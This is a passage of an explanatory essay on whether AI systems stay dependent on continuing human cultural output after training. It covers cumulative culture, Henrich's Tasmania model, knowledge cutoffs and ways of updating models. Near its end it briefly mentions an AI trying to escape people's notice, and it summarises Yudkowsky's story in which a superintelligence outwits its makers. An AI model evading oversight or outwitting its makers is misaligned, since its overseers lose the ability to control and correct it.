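# Whether AI systems stay dependent on continuing human cultural output after training

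## Cumulative culture and how language models learn from it

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that build up over generations as people learn from others and add improvements. Medicine, boatbuilding and algebra all developed this way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from the written part of this culture. Developers train them on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, that stops at a certain date while the culture keeps growing. How much a model still needs from living people after training depends partly on the model and partly on how a culture preserves its knowledge and adds to it. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied for decades how cultures do this, mostly without considering computers.

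### The ratchet

The usual account of cultural change has three parts. Variation arises when someone does a thing differently, whether through insight or a copying mistake. Transmission happens when others learn the new way. Selection is the tendency of some ways to spread at the expense of others, often because people copy whoever seems to be doing well. Animal behavior can go through all three steps. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives the example of meerkat pups that learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food experimenters had introduced. The habit spread but did not develop further. For a culture to count as cumulative, the cycle has to repeat, with later changes improving on earlier ones.

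The psychologist Michael Tomasello popularised the image of cumulative culture as a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Someone invents a crude version of a tool, somebody else improves it, and the group keeps the improvement, perhaps unchanged for many generations, until someone improves it again. Tomasello's claim that only humans do this now looks too strong. Mesoudi and Thornton point to homing pigeons, which found shorter routes over five "generations" in which a naive bird repeatedly replaced the more experienced member of a pair. Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that open-endedness is what sets human culture apart. While a pigeon's route can only get so short, human inventions keep creating new things to invent, as the car did for the rubber tyre.

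The bone-tipped arrows made by the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, show what the ratchet can produce. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that making one took 14 steps and seven tools, four of which were used only for making arrows. It also took four kinds of wood, all of which needed straightening, and six other materials. Small errors in the barbs or the feathering ruined the arrow. A clever person working alone would not arrive at this process in a lifetime. Fuegian arrow-makers learned it from other people, who had already made most of the mistakes. Henrich later argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that learning from others made the human species what it is.

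### How a culture might lose what it knows

Henrich's 2004 paper is best known for a case in which cumulative culture seems to have gone backwards. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders' entire toolkit had about 24 items, while the people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had also lost some of their earlier technology. At one site, Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, after which the bone tools disappear. Henrich lists fishhooks, nets, boomerangs and cold-weather clothing among the things the islanders had lost or never developed.

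He blamed the number of people in contact with one another. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results also scatter, with a spread β, so that a few learners get lucky and surpass the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the luckiest of them will be: with N learners, and with the bell-like, long-tailed curve that Henrich assumes (a Gumbel distribution), the best one ends up on average β(0.577 + ln N) above the typical one. The next generation copies that person and again loses α. The change in average skill per generation is therefore

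Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

and skill grows only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill that is hard to copy, with α eight times β, the threshold works out at about 1,670 learners. For an easier one, with α seven times β, it is about 620. Henrich put the Tasmanian pool at 800 to 1,000 learners out of some 4,000 inhabitants. A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would thus send the harder skill into decline while the easier one went on improving, only more slowly. This fits Henrich's reading of the archaeology, in which stone tools got somewhat finer while more complicated equipment vanished.

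Other researchers dispute nearly every step of this. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one meant little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards the islanders still wove baskets and made bark canoes, which were both harder to make. (Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich calls them crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming.) Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that learners in small societies seek out the best practitioner, since field studies mostly find that children learn from their parents. Of the eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival cause, six found no link between population size and cultural complexity.

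Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Change slows down, but the threshold stays the same, and population size stops mattering only if everyone copies only their parents. This answer seems mathematically right. In response to the six negative studies, they argued that the relevant measure is the number of people who share information, including across group boundaries, rather than the census population. This is also fair, but it means that census figures can no longer refute the theory, and the number of people who share information is much harder to measure. On Tasmania itself, they deferred to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on that case.

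Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the curve in Henrich's model with a normal distribution and still found that a shrinking population loses skill, though somewhat less. Laboratory results are mixed. A review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, cites experiments in which larger or partially connected groups accumulated more. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who folded paper planes improved over the generations when they could learn from one predecessor but not when they could learn from two or four, possibly because they had too much to keep in mind. Tasmania is better treated as an illustration of the model than as proof of it. Skills that exist only in people have to be relearned constantly and can decline if too few people relearn them well, but how often this has happened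 is an open question.

Copying a computer file loses nothing, so α is zero, and every copy is identical, so β is also zero. Henrich's equation then gives a change of zero however many copies (N) there are, so the file's contents neither degrade nor improve.

### How a language model is made

After training, a language model is a file containing a fixed set of calculations and a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Almost everything the model has taken from human culture is in the weights, and training puts it there in stages.

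In pretraining, developers break a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole collection, this lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The next line of a proof or a recipe is easier to predict if the weights capture something of how proofs and recipes go, so the model gains a great deal of knowledge by learning to predict, without anyone explicitly teaching it facts or rules of grammar. This knowledge comes only from what people recorded, whereas a Fuegian apprentice could watch the arrow-maker's hands. Henrich thinks that even watching shows a learner only part of the skill.

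A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it to do both by adjusting its weights towards examples of good answers. They also reward some of the model's own answers over others, based on people's ratings, a second model that imitates those ratings, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

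After release, a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The user's messages and any attached documents go into the context, the text from which the model computes its reply. Many systems also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code, and the results go into the context too. When the session ends, that material has no further effect unless a program stores it and supplies it again. New information can therefore reach the system only through further training or through the context. Without either, the system has only what people had recorded up to its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

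### Stock and flow

*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* quotes a definition of cumulative culture in which innovations enter a population's "stock of skills and knowledge". Here, the stock is the human record that exists at a given date, and the flow is what people add to it afterwards, such as later news, new textbooks, court rulings and experimental results. Pretraining gives a model a large part of the stock. But humans got from the first pointed sticks to the bone-tipped arrow through the flow, which people kept up over a very long time, each working from the stock of their own day.

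The question is what AI systems still need from that flow after training, and whether they stop needing it once they can check their own output, run their own experiments and learn from one another. Some parts of the cultural process are easy for them. Copying is trivial for software, and a model can give many different answers to the same prompt because it picks its tokens partly at random. Selection is harder because it requires telling better answers from worse ones. If the model can't do this reliably, it needs a person, a proof checker or a test in the physical world. Retention also takes work, since a good answer doesn't help in the next session unless someone saves it and feeds it back to the model. A further question is whether groups of AI agents could run the whole cycle among themselves, and so have a culture of their own.

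### Technology or agent

One influential answer is that large AI models are a means by which people use what other people know, so asking whether they stay dependent on human culture misdescribes them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025), published in *Science*, groups them with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. It compares a model to a price, which compresses what countless buyers and sellers know into one usable number and discards the rest. A model does something similar to text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

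Farrell and colleagues distinguish people from cultural technologies, which they think include large models. People perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies pass on and organise what people learn and create, and would have nothing to pass on without them. Farrell and colleagues maintain that large models only sample and generate, and that more data and computing power will not turn them into agents. They add that developers rely on tens of thousands of people to rate outputs and that users supply further knowledge by the way they write their prompts. They also expect models to be least accurate on what was rare in the training data or entirely new, which includes much of what a growing culture adds. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a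 category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

If Farrell and colleagues are right, AI systems depend on continuing human cultural output almost by definition, as a library depends on authors. But their claim is about a kind of system, and developers can change the system. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day seek out truth as people do, though in 2025 they judged all such systems very far from it. Their description fits a model that only continues text better than it fits one that runs code, reads the error message and tries again. The second model acts on something outside itself and uses the result to correct its output, even if only inside a computer.

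Others hold that machines already add to culture. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes generative AI systems as having begun to operate as "independent sources of innovation". *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that a machine's discovery can enter human culture and stay there. In the experiment, 1,155 people played a game on networks of linked points. Each player chose ten moves, each worth from −50 to +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only those moves led to the most valuable links. Only one of the 600 players in the all-human groups found it. Fifteen other groups had three machine players in the first of their five generations. The machines had learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks in the time that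 humans needed for six. Later players could use scores to choose a predecessor to learn from, but didn't know which ones were machines. In nine of the fifteen groups, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation.

The machine players were not language models, so the result does not contradict the narrower claim of Farrell and colleagues. But it is evidence against any general rule that variation worth keeping must come from people. The machines had copied nobody, although the experimenters had supplied the game and its scoring. People then adopted the strategy because it was easy enough to learn once they had seen it. People will not always be able to learn what a machine has found, and when they can't, they have to keep using the machine. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo, a program from which human Go players have learned new moves, with AlphaFold, which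 predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has so far given biologists no new intuition for doing it themselves.

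## What it means to depend on living humans

Whether AI systems depend on people is hard to settle because "depend" has two meanings, which Baldwin (1980) distinguished in *Interdependence and power* when writing about relations between states. In the weaker sense, a thing depends on whatever affects it. In the stronger sense, it depends on whatever it needs and would be worse off without.

ChatGPT depends on human sources at least in the weaker sense. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton researchers questioned it through 160 users' accounts. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of voting information that OpenAI had built into it. About a week after the election, none did. ChatGPT still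 answered, though by then the questions were about how people should have voted. These results don't show how much worse the answers would be without any human source. Testing that would require removing the sources.

Baldwin quotes the economist Albert Hirschman, who measured a country's dependence on trade by what it would lose if the trade stopped. Hirschman pointed out that this loss equals what the country gains from trade.

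### Stopping the flow

Suppose that from a given day nothing that people say, write or record reaches any AI system, except requests to carry out a task. The machines keep running, and the archive of everything recorded up to that day stays intact. For any one task, let A(t) be how well AI systems would have done it at time t if the flow had continued, and B(t) how well they do it without the flow. The two are equal on the day of the stop, t = 0. Afterwards A(t) − B(t) measures the dependence, and B can go three ways:

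- The ability falls: B(t) < B(0).
- It stands still: B(t) = B(0).
- It grows, but more slowly than it would have: B(0) < B(t) < A(t).

If AI systems cut off from new human output keep up on a task with systems that still receive it, they do not depend on that output for the task. Evidence that progress would slow without new human output is not evidence that it would stop or reverse.

The philosopher Karl Popper described a similar thought experiment in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968). A catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everything people have learned about them. Civilisation may recover after much suffering if the libraries survive and people can still learn from them, but if the libraries are destroyed too, it won't re-emerge for many millennia. Popper also imagined a later civilisation finding and deciphering human libraries after humanity had died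 out. In the AI version, the libraries and machines survive, but living people stop contributing. Recovery in Popper's version requires a reader who can learn from the books and rebuild from there, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems are readers of that kind.

People have to stay alive in this experiment. If they died, there would be no elections to report and nobody to enjoy a novel, so AI systems would seem to lose the ability to report news or write novels only because those tasks had disappeared.

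### Four tasks

AI systems' election reporting would suffer immediately if people stopped collecting results. The United States has no national body that does this, so reporters for the news agency AP gather results from counties and precincts, by phone or electronically (AP, 2026). In a general election, AP may update its count 21,000 times an hour. It planned to send out more than 4,000 reporters for the 2026 midterms, and both Google and OpenAI had arranged to use its results, according to The Korea Times' *How US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (2026). Without these results, a chatbot could still explain how the Senate works or make a forecast from old polls, but it would have no way to determine who had won. In 2024, instead of letting ChatGPT answer, OpenAI referred about two million queries about the presidential election results to outlets such as AP and Reuters,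 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability*.

Access to new human output does not guarantee correct answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbot products in October 2026, in which 13.9% of answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. A fair measure of dependence therefore compares a system cut off from new human output with the system people actually have, including its mistakes.

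Proving a theorem is close to the opposite case, because a correct proof does not go out of date. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, needs no news. An AI cut off from new human output should at least keep its ability to prove a given statement, and may improve if it can learn from proofs that the checker has accepted. It would lose mathematicians' new definitions and conjectures, and their sense of which results matter. Popper remarked that a computer could print tables of logarithms in which each figure represents a theorem, and that nobody might ever look at many of them. A cut-off AI could likewise go on proving theorems indefinitely, but whether that would be progress in mathematics depends on whether progress requires somebody to want the results.

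Designing a drug falls somewhere between the two. The archive contains much of chemistry, so the ability to propose promising molecules would not decline, and an automated laboratory that was still running could test them on cells. Finding out whether a drug helps patients requires giving it to them, and doctors learn about pain or nausea mostly from what patients say. A blood test, however, requires a living body but nobody's knowledge or opinion. If instruments may still take such readings, the system can learn from measuring people, even though being measured contributes nothing to culture. Some of the archive would also become wrong as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Drug design would probably improve more slowly overall, and get worse where the disease changes.

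The novel is the hardest case to classify, because people have to want to read it. The archive holds plenty of fiction to learn from, and a model would write no worse the day after it was cut off from new human writing. But readers' tastes would change, and the system would have no way to detect the change. Its novels could lose their appeal slowly, since people still buy the novels of Jane Austen, who died in 1817. Sameness might be a more immediate problem. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which the output of generative AI became more homogeneous before anyone retrained a model on it. If this holds for novels, a cut-off system would have trouble surprising its readers, but so might one that still received new human writing.

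### What people supply

Each task draws on a different part of continuing human cultural output. Current facts, such as vote counts, show how the world has changed. Training text is new writing in bulk, which developers can use for pretraining whether or not it contains news. Judgement covers people's verdicts on what is true, good or worth doing, including ratings, corrections and the choice of one book over another. Discoveries are things nobody knew before, such as a new proof or the cause of a disease. One document can supply several of these. A report of a drug trial, for example, may contain a discovery and the researchers' judgement of how far to trust it, and is also training text.

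They are still worth separating, because each might have a different substitute. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, gives a reason to distinguish new text from changed facts. Le trained a small language model in repeated rounds, each time from the same starting weights, on 30% human text and 70% text from the previous round's model. In one set of runs, the human text came from a new part of the collection each round. The training material covered the rare words of the current part as well as it did when the source never changed (0.700 against 0.698 on Le's scale). Other runs used statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived. When 40% of the people moved between rounds, the model placed only 12% of them correctly, down from 19% when nobody moved. For another 8%, it named a city where the person used to live. New writing mostly adds to old writing without contradicting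 it, whereas a move makes the old statement false. Le's model was tiny by current standards and the facts were artificial, but the distinction should matter for large models too.

It can be just as hard to separate a need for human judgement from a need for current facts. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes how three leading AI tools repeated a fabricated allegation against a Senate candidate. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the allegation, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft, whose Copilot was one of the three, blamed the limited reliable information initially available. The tools already had access to the claim but at first lacked a human judgement about it.

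### Who depends, and on what

All of this is informational dependence, the need for knowledge, data or judgement that only living people supply. AI systems also depend materially on human labour to make chips, generate power and repair machines. The thought experiment sets this aside by assuming that the technicians keep working but give the machines no information. A chess program that learned by playing against itself needs no human games but still needs people to keep the power on, while robots that could maintain their own hardware indefinitely might still have to ask people what they want.

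A trained model and its developer depend on people in different ways. The model's weights do not change when the flow stops, so the model forgets nothing. The developer wants a better successor, which may need text, ratings or discoveries that the old model can do without. Le's theory makes part of this difference explicit. Let q be the share of facts that a line of models has right, σ the fraction that survives copying from one model to the next, and u the fraction that changes in the world. With no fresh human data,

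qₜ₊₁ = σ(1 − u)qₜ

A single model that stays in use loses no facts to copying, so σ is 1. If 5% of the facts in some field change every year, a model that began with all of them right has about 60% right after ten years. If the developer instead replaces the model every year with one trained only on its predecessor's output, and 90% of the facts survive each copying, only about 21% are right after ten years. But if the archive is intact, developers can train successors on that too. When Le kept all the earlier training data at every step, simple word-counting models lost none of their rare words. An archive can therefore prevent forgetting, but a system still needs new information to stay up to date.

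Other sources might be able to supply what people supply now, and the sociologist Richard Emerson's definition of dependence accounts for this. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), one party's dependence on another rises with how much it cares about a goal the other can help it reach, and falls with how easily it can reach that goal elsewhere. Emerson was writing about people and groups, and for a chatbot the caring may have to be its developer's, but the second half of the definition applies directly. Decision Desk HQ, a company that tracks election results, takes about 80% of the votes it processes from official websites or manual monitoring, and reporters collect the rest. Software could read more of those websites, but it could not replace the voters, because an election result is a fact about what people chose. Baldwin notes that a country may depend on trade without depending on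 any particular partner, and an AI system could likewise need fresh information without needing it from people.

Human cultural output is now also partly a product of AI. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that AI may increasingly mediate how culture is created, transmitted and selected. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that reliance on generative AI could make people's work less varied and so slow cumulative culture. In Henrich's model of skill, less variation means a smaller spread (β) among learners, so there are fewer lucky improvements to copy.

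Le models another way AI could reduce the flow, through people's use of it and without anyone deciding to stop it. People can find out a fact themselves with effort c, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, or ask the model with almost no effort. They switch to asking the model as long as that leaves them better off, and the next model learns from what they write. The model's accuracy settles at 1 − c, or 70% if c is 0.3. At that point, people are no better off than they were without the model. This result assumes that finding out takes everyone the same effort, and Le has not tested it on real users.

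### The argument for lasting dependence

VICE gives the popular version of the argument in a few words: "AI models cannot evolve without us." Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. The capability of AI systems rests on cumulative culture.
2. Culture is a process, which people keep going by using, correcting and adding to what they know.
3. A trained model holds only a snapshot of that process.
4. Model output cannot replace what living people add.
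5. So AI systems that cut themselves off from people would stagnate or decline.

A system that reached broad competence from measurements or simulations, with little or no human text, would refute premise 1, but one that learned a single game this way would refute it only for that game. The premise is also about where capability came from, so it cannot establish lasting dependence by itself, just as learning algebra from a teacher doesn't mean needing the teacher forever.

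Premise 2 would be doubtful if a record of a culture could replace the living process that produced it. Popper's thought experiment about surviving libraries suggests evidence to look for, such as a group that restored a lost craft from documents alone and then improved it. The more often this works, the less a culture needs an unbroken chain of practitioners.

Premise 3 is true of a file of weights almost by definition. But the argument works only if it is also true of the whole system, including any tools, memory and sensors. A counterexample would be a system that gathered new information without any person supplying it, kept that information, and became more capable as a result.

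The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Refuting it would require AI systems that keep improving over several generations without new human contributions, using only what models and machines produce, and that keep pace with systems still receiving those contributions. Matching them once would be weaker evidence, since losses can take several rounds to appear. Le observes that when models train on their own output, every remedy that works brings in information from outside the loop. A person can supply that information, but a proof checker or an experiment might too.

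The conclusion follows only if premise 4 holds for every kind of output that matters. Suppose machines can replace people's proofs but not their reactions to novels. An AI system that cut itself off from human output would then write increasingly dated fiction while its mathematics kept improving, and statement 5 would be false as a general claim. It would still be true that a system stagnates or declines at tasks that require something only people can supply. How much this narrower dependence matters depends on how the tasks are connected. If progress in mathematics and engineering leads to better instruments and robots, machines may gradually learn to replace more of what people supply. But if most research turns out to need some form of human judgement that machines cannot replace, the lack of that judgement could hold back nearly all other work.

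## Knowledge cutoffs and the need for current facts

A trained model runs short of current facts before anything else people supply, because its weights stay fixed while the world changes. Developers also have to stop collecting text before release to leave time for training and testing. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 as the end of that model's training data and July 24 as its release date. The gap used to be longer. For an older model, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists cutoffs of August 2025 for training data and May 2025 for "reliable knowledge", which was already six months old when Anthropic released the model in late November 2025.

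By autumn 2026, the stated knowledge cutoffs of the leading models were only months old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 for the company's most capable model, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 but adds that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, 14 months earlier.

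### Stated and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. They found it by measuring perplexity, the standard score for how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best.

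Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, did best on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajamas, a later family of models, had a March 2023 Wikipedia copy in its training data but did best on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that training data came from versions older than 2023. Most of the old text came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because even a recent crawl picks up many outdated copies of articles. Software that removes duplicates had missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile avoided this problem partly because its makers had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, and the effective cutoff became earlier when the repeats were removed.

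Those models are small and old, but newer ones have a similar problem with software. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for particular versions of software libraries, the collections of ready-made functions that programmers reuse. Scores on functions that had changed between versions fell by 4.8 points over the period before a model's cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. *LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training. If that is right, some staleness is unavoidable. People keep writing about a new release or a new law for years, so the last months before any cutoff will always have the least text about them.

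A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, which may cover only pretraining, and that user ratings collected later add a little newer information. Anthropic lists February 2025 as Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge cutoff in its model comparisons, but gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data on its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* The February date presumably refers to reliable knowledge.

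### What gets worse after the cutoff

In *Mind the Gap*, an early DeepMind study of this problem, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on articles up to September 2017 and a second on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on other articles from those two years. On the largest news collection, the first model's perplexity was 16% higher (21.33 against 18.38), and the difference grew with every month after the end of training. On scientific abstracts it was 8% higher. Performance fell most on names and numbers, and it fell faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Words that had been rare or absent before, such as "Brexiteers" and "Novichok", had a perplexity of about 110, five times the overall figure. Making the model larger did not help, and a smaller model with more recent training text could beat one 60% larger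 without it.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models with 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news reported them. It scores each answer from 0 to 2. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then dropped sharply, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is more worrying for users. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff, yet it declined only 32% of the later questions and got most of the others wrong.

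In medicine the decline is more gradual. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on clinical guidelines and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. This may differ from Grok-4's sudden drop because a celebrity's death produces hundreds of articles within a day, while a guideline takes years to reach textbooks and papers.

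More capable models know more, but their knowledge doesn't obviously go out of date more slowly. In *LibEvoBench*, the performance of three sizes of Qwen3.5 declined along almost identical curves, though the larger models started higher. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about statutes, cites earlier experiments in which newer models often declined faster on questions about the future.

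The size of the measured decline also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight leading models showed no drop after their cutoffs on questions that a language model wrote from scientific papers spanning 26 months, but a drop appeared when the same papers were turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. Rewording coding problems without changing their solutions could also make a known drop disappear. *Test of Time* attributes this to the way the questions were generated. A possible reason is that filling in a blank requires the exact fact, whereas a fuller question may contain enough information to reason from. A model with outdated facts is not necessarily worse at reasoning, which is also why researchers are interested in vintage models, trained only on text from before a chosen historical date.

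### Ways of keeping up

Retraining from scratch is the most thorough way to update a model and the most expensive, since the developer pays again to teach it everything it already had right. The model's knowledge still goes out of date between training runs. New text also helps less than expected when old copies outnumber it, as they did for RedPajamas. A developer can filter out the old copies or repeat the newest version, but can't train on articles about recent months until people write them.

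Continued pretraining starts from the existing weights and trains them further on newer text. It takes less computing than training from scratch, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages what the model learned earlier. Mixing old text back in can limit the damage but requires more computing. Apple's *TiC-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for repeatedly updating models in this way on web text. Updates may also be uneven. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4's two drops reflect an initial training run that ended in early 2023 and a later, more selective addition. The same explanation would fit Google's warning about Gemini 3.8 Flash.

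Search puts current text into the model's context without changing its weights. The system first has to recognise that a question needs current information. It then writes a query, a search engine returns pages, a program copies passages from them into the context, and the model answers from those passages. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect of context in a simple case, the prediction of new words. When a new word first appeared in an article, its perplexity was about 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first occurrence was still in the context and over 2,700 if it was not.

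Supplying current facts through search adds a cost to every request. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 20,000 tokens of search results cost 20 cents, plus any fee for the search itself. Long requests are charged at a higher rate per token, so filling the input to its limit of 922,000 tokens costs about $18. That rules out giving the model all recent news each time.

A model with access to search may not use it when a question requires current facts. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical attention. The model answered from older, laxer American standards and did not mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. The question does not appear to be about recent events, so even a model with access to search might not have searched. If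 a model does search, the results may be incomplete, or wrong, as they were when chatbots repeated the fabricated allegation against a Senate candidate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer optional web search with their leading models. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that a customer's administrator can disable it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers also make arrangements with particular suppliers, such as Democracy Works and AP for elections. News licensed as training text serves a different purpose. Systems that use these sources still depend on people, but search shifts that dependence from the time of training to the time of the question.

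The remaining remedy is memory that updates in use. The simplest form, saving notes between sessions, takes little computation, but notes go out of date, and a mistake in one can mislead the model repeatedly. A more ambitious form changes the weights while the model works. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this by training their model a little further on each stretch of new text as it arrived. Perplexity fell from 110 to 66 on the new words, but only from 22.45 to 22.17 over all words. The overall drop closed about a fifth of the gap to the model trained on up-to-date text. Newer methods may do better than this 2021 experiment, but any method that learns from a stream of new text needs that text to keep arriving.

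### Who makes the facts

Some facts exist because people make them, such as laws, shop prices and the latest version of a program. These facts can closely resemble natural ones, as the lead limit does. When the legal limit changed in February 2024, the effect of 15 micrograms of lead on the body stayed the same. A laboratory could measure that effect at any time, but no blood test could have revealed the new limit, because officials had to choose it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar kind of fact, who holds an office, to separate models that name a former holder from models that name somebody who never held the post. Naming a former holder means giving a fact that has expired, which only news of what people have done can correct.

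Instruments can record other facts without anyone describing them. Thermometers record the weather, and satellites photograph forests and sea ice. People still build and repair the equipment, but that is material dependence. A system with a working feed of measurements can detect a flood without a news report. It needs no feed for facts that don't change, such as theorems and the boiling point of water at a given pressure.

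Most of the knowledge that became outdated in these tests was about things humans made or did, such as politicians' names, political slogans, sports results and changed software functions. Functions that hadn't changed caused no decline. News articles exaggerate this pattern because journalists write mainly about people. Knowledge of scientific abstracts became outdated too, and some of what was new in them must have been discoveries about nature. Covid-19 involved both kinds of fact, since a machine could read the virus's genome, but people chose its name and closed the borders. Still, much of what systems need from the news seems to be knowledge of what humans are doing.

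An AI system needs to keep up with most current affairs only as long as humans matter to its plans. A program that only proves theorems can ignore elections. One that sells goods has to follow prices, taxes and fashions, and one that competes with people or tries to escape their notice has to follow what they do.

An AI system that needs current facts doesn't need anyone to write for it, just as an ornithologist depends on birds for information but doesn't need their cooperation. Cameras can show that a factory has closed or that ships are waiting outside a port, and a program can install new software and test which functions have changed. A system can also read what people write for one another. That writing is still human cultural output, but it is hard to cut off in practice while people keep publishing.

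Observation is weaker where a fact depends on wording or on something people keep private. An AI system could learn little about a new tax rule from satellite pictures of a parliament. It could use cameras outside polling stations to estimate how many people voted, but with a secret ballot it would need the vote count to know who won.

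## How far a system can reason from a fixed record

An AI system that receives nothing new can still draw conclusions from its archive that nobody has drawn. Einstein worked out general relativity, his theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, mostly by reasoning from facts physicists already knew. If the human record holds enough such facts, a system could make many future discoveries without further help from people. Some writers think a good enough reasoner would need only a tiny part of that record.

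### A webcam and a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents the boldest version of this idea. In the sky above a very intelligent human civilisation, one star brightens or dims every second, and people record the changes as ones and zeros. The flickering stops after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. The bits form a grid with regular patterns. After years of work, physicists have two main theories. The grid either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and only the five-dimensional theory fits it. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as people expect. They conclude that they live in a simulation run by rather unintelligent aliens, whom they eventually outwit.

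Here, humanity represents a superintelligent AI and the aliens represent its makers. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

This claim needs four premises:

1. The laws of physics are short enough to write down.
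2. A reasoner can invent the mathematics in advance, as Bernhard Riemann developed curved geometry before Einstein had a use for it.
3. The reasoner has enough computing power to compare a vast number of theories with each frame.
4. The frames are correlated with whatever it wants to know.

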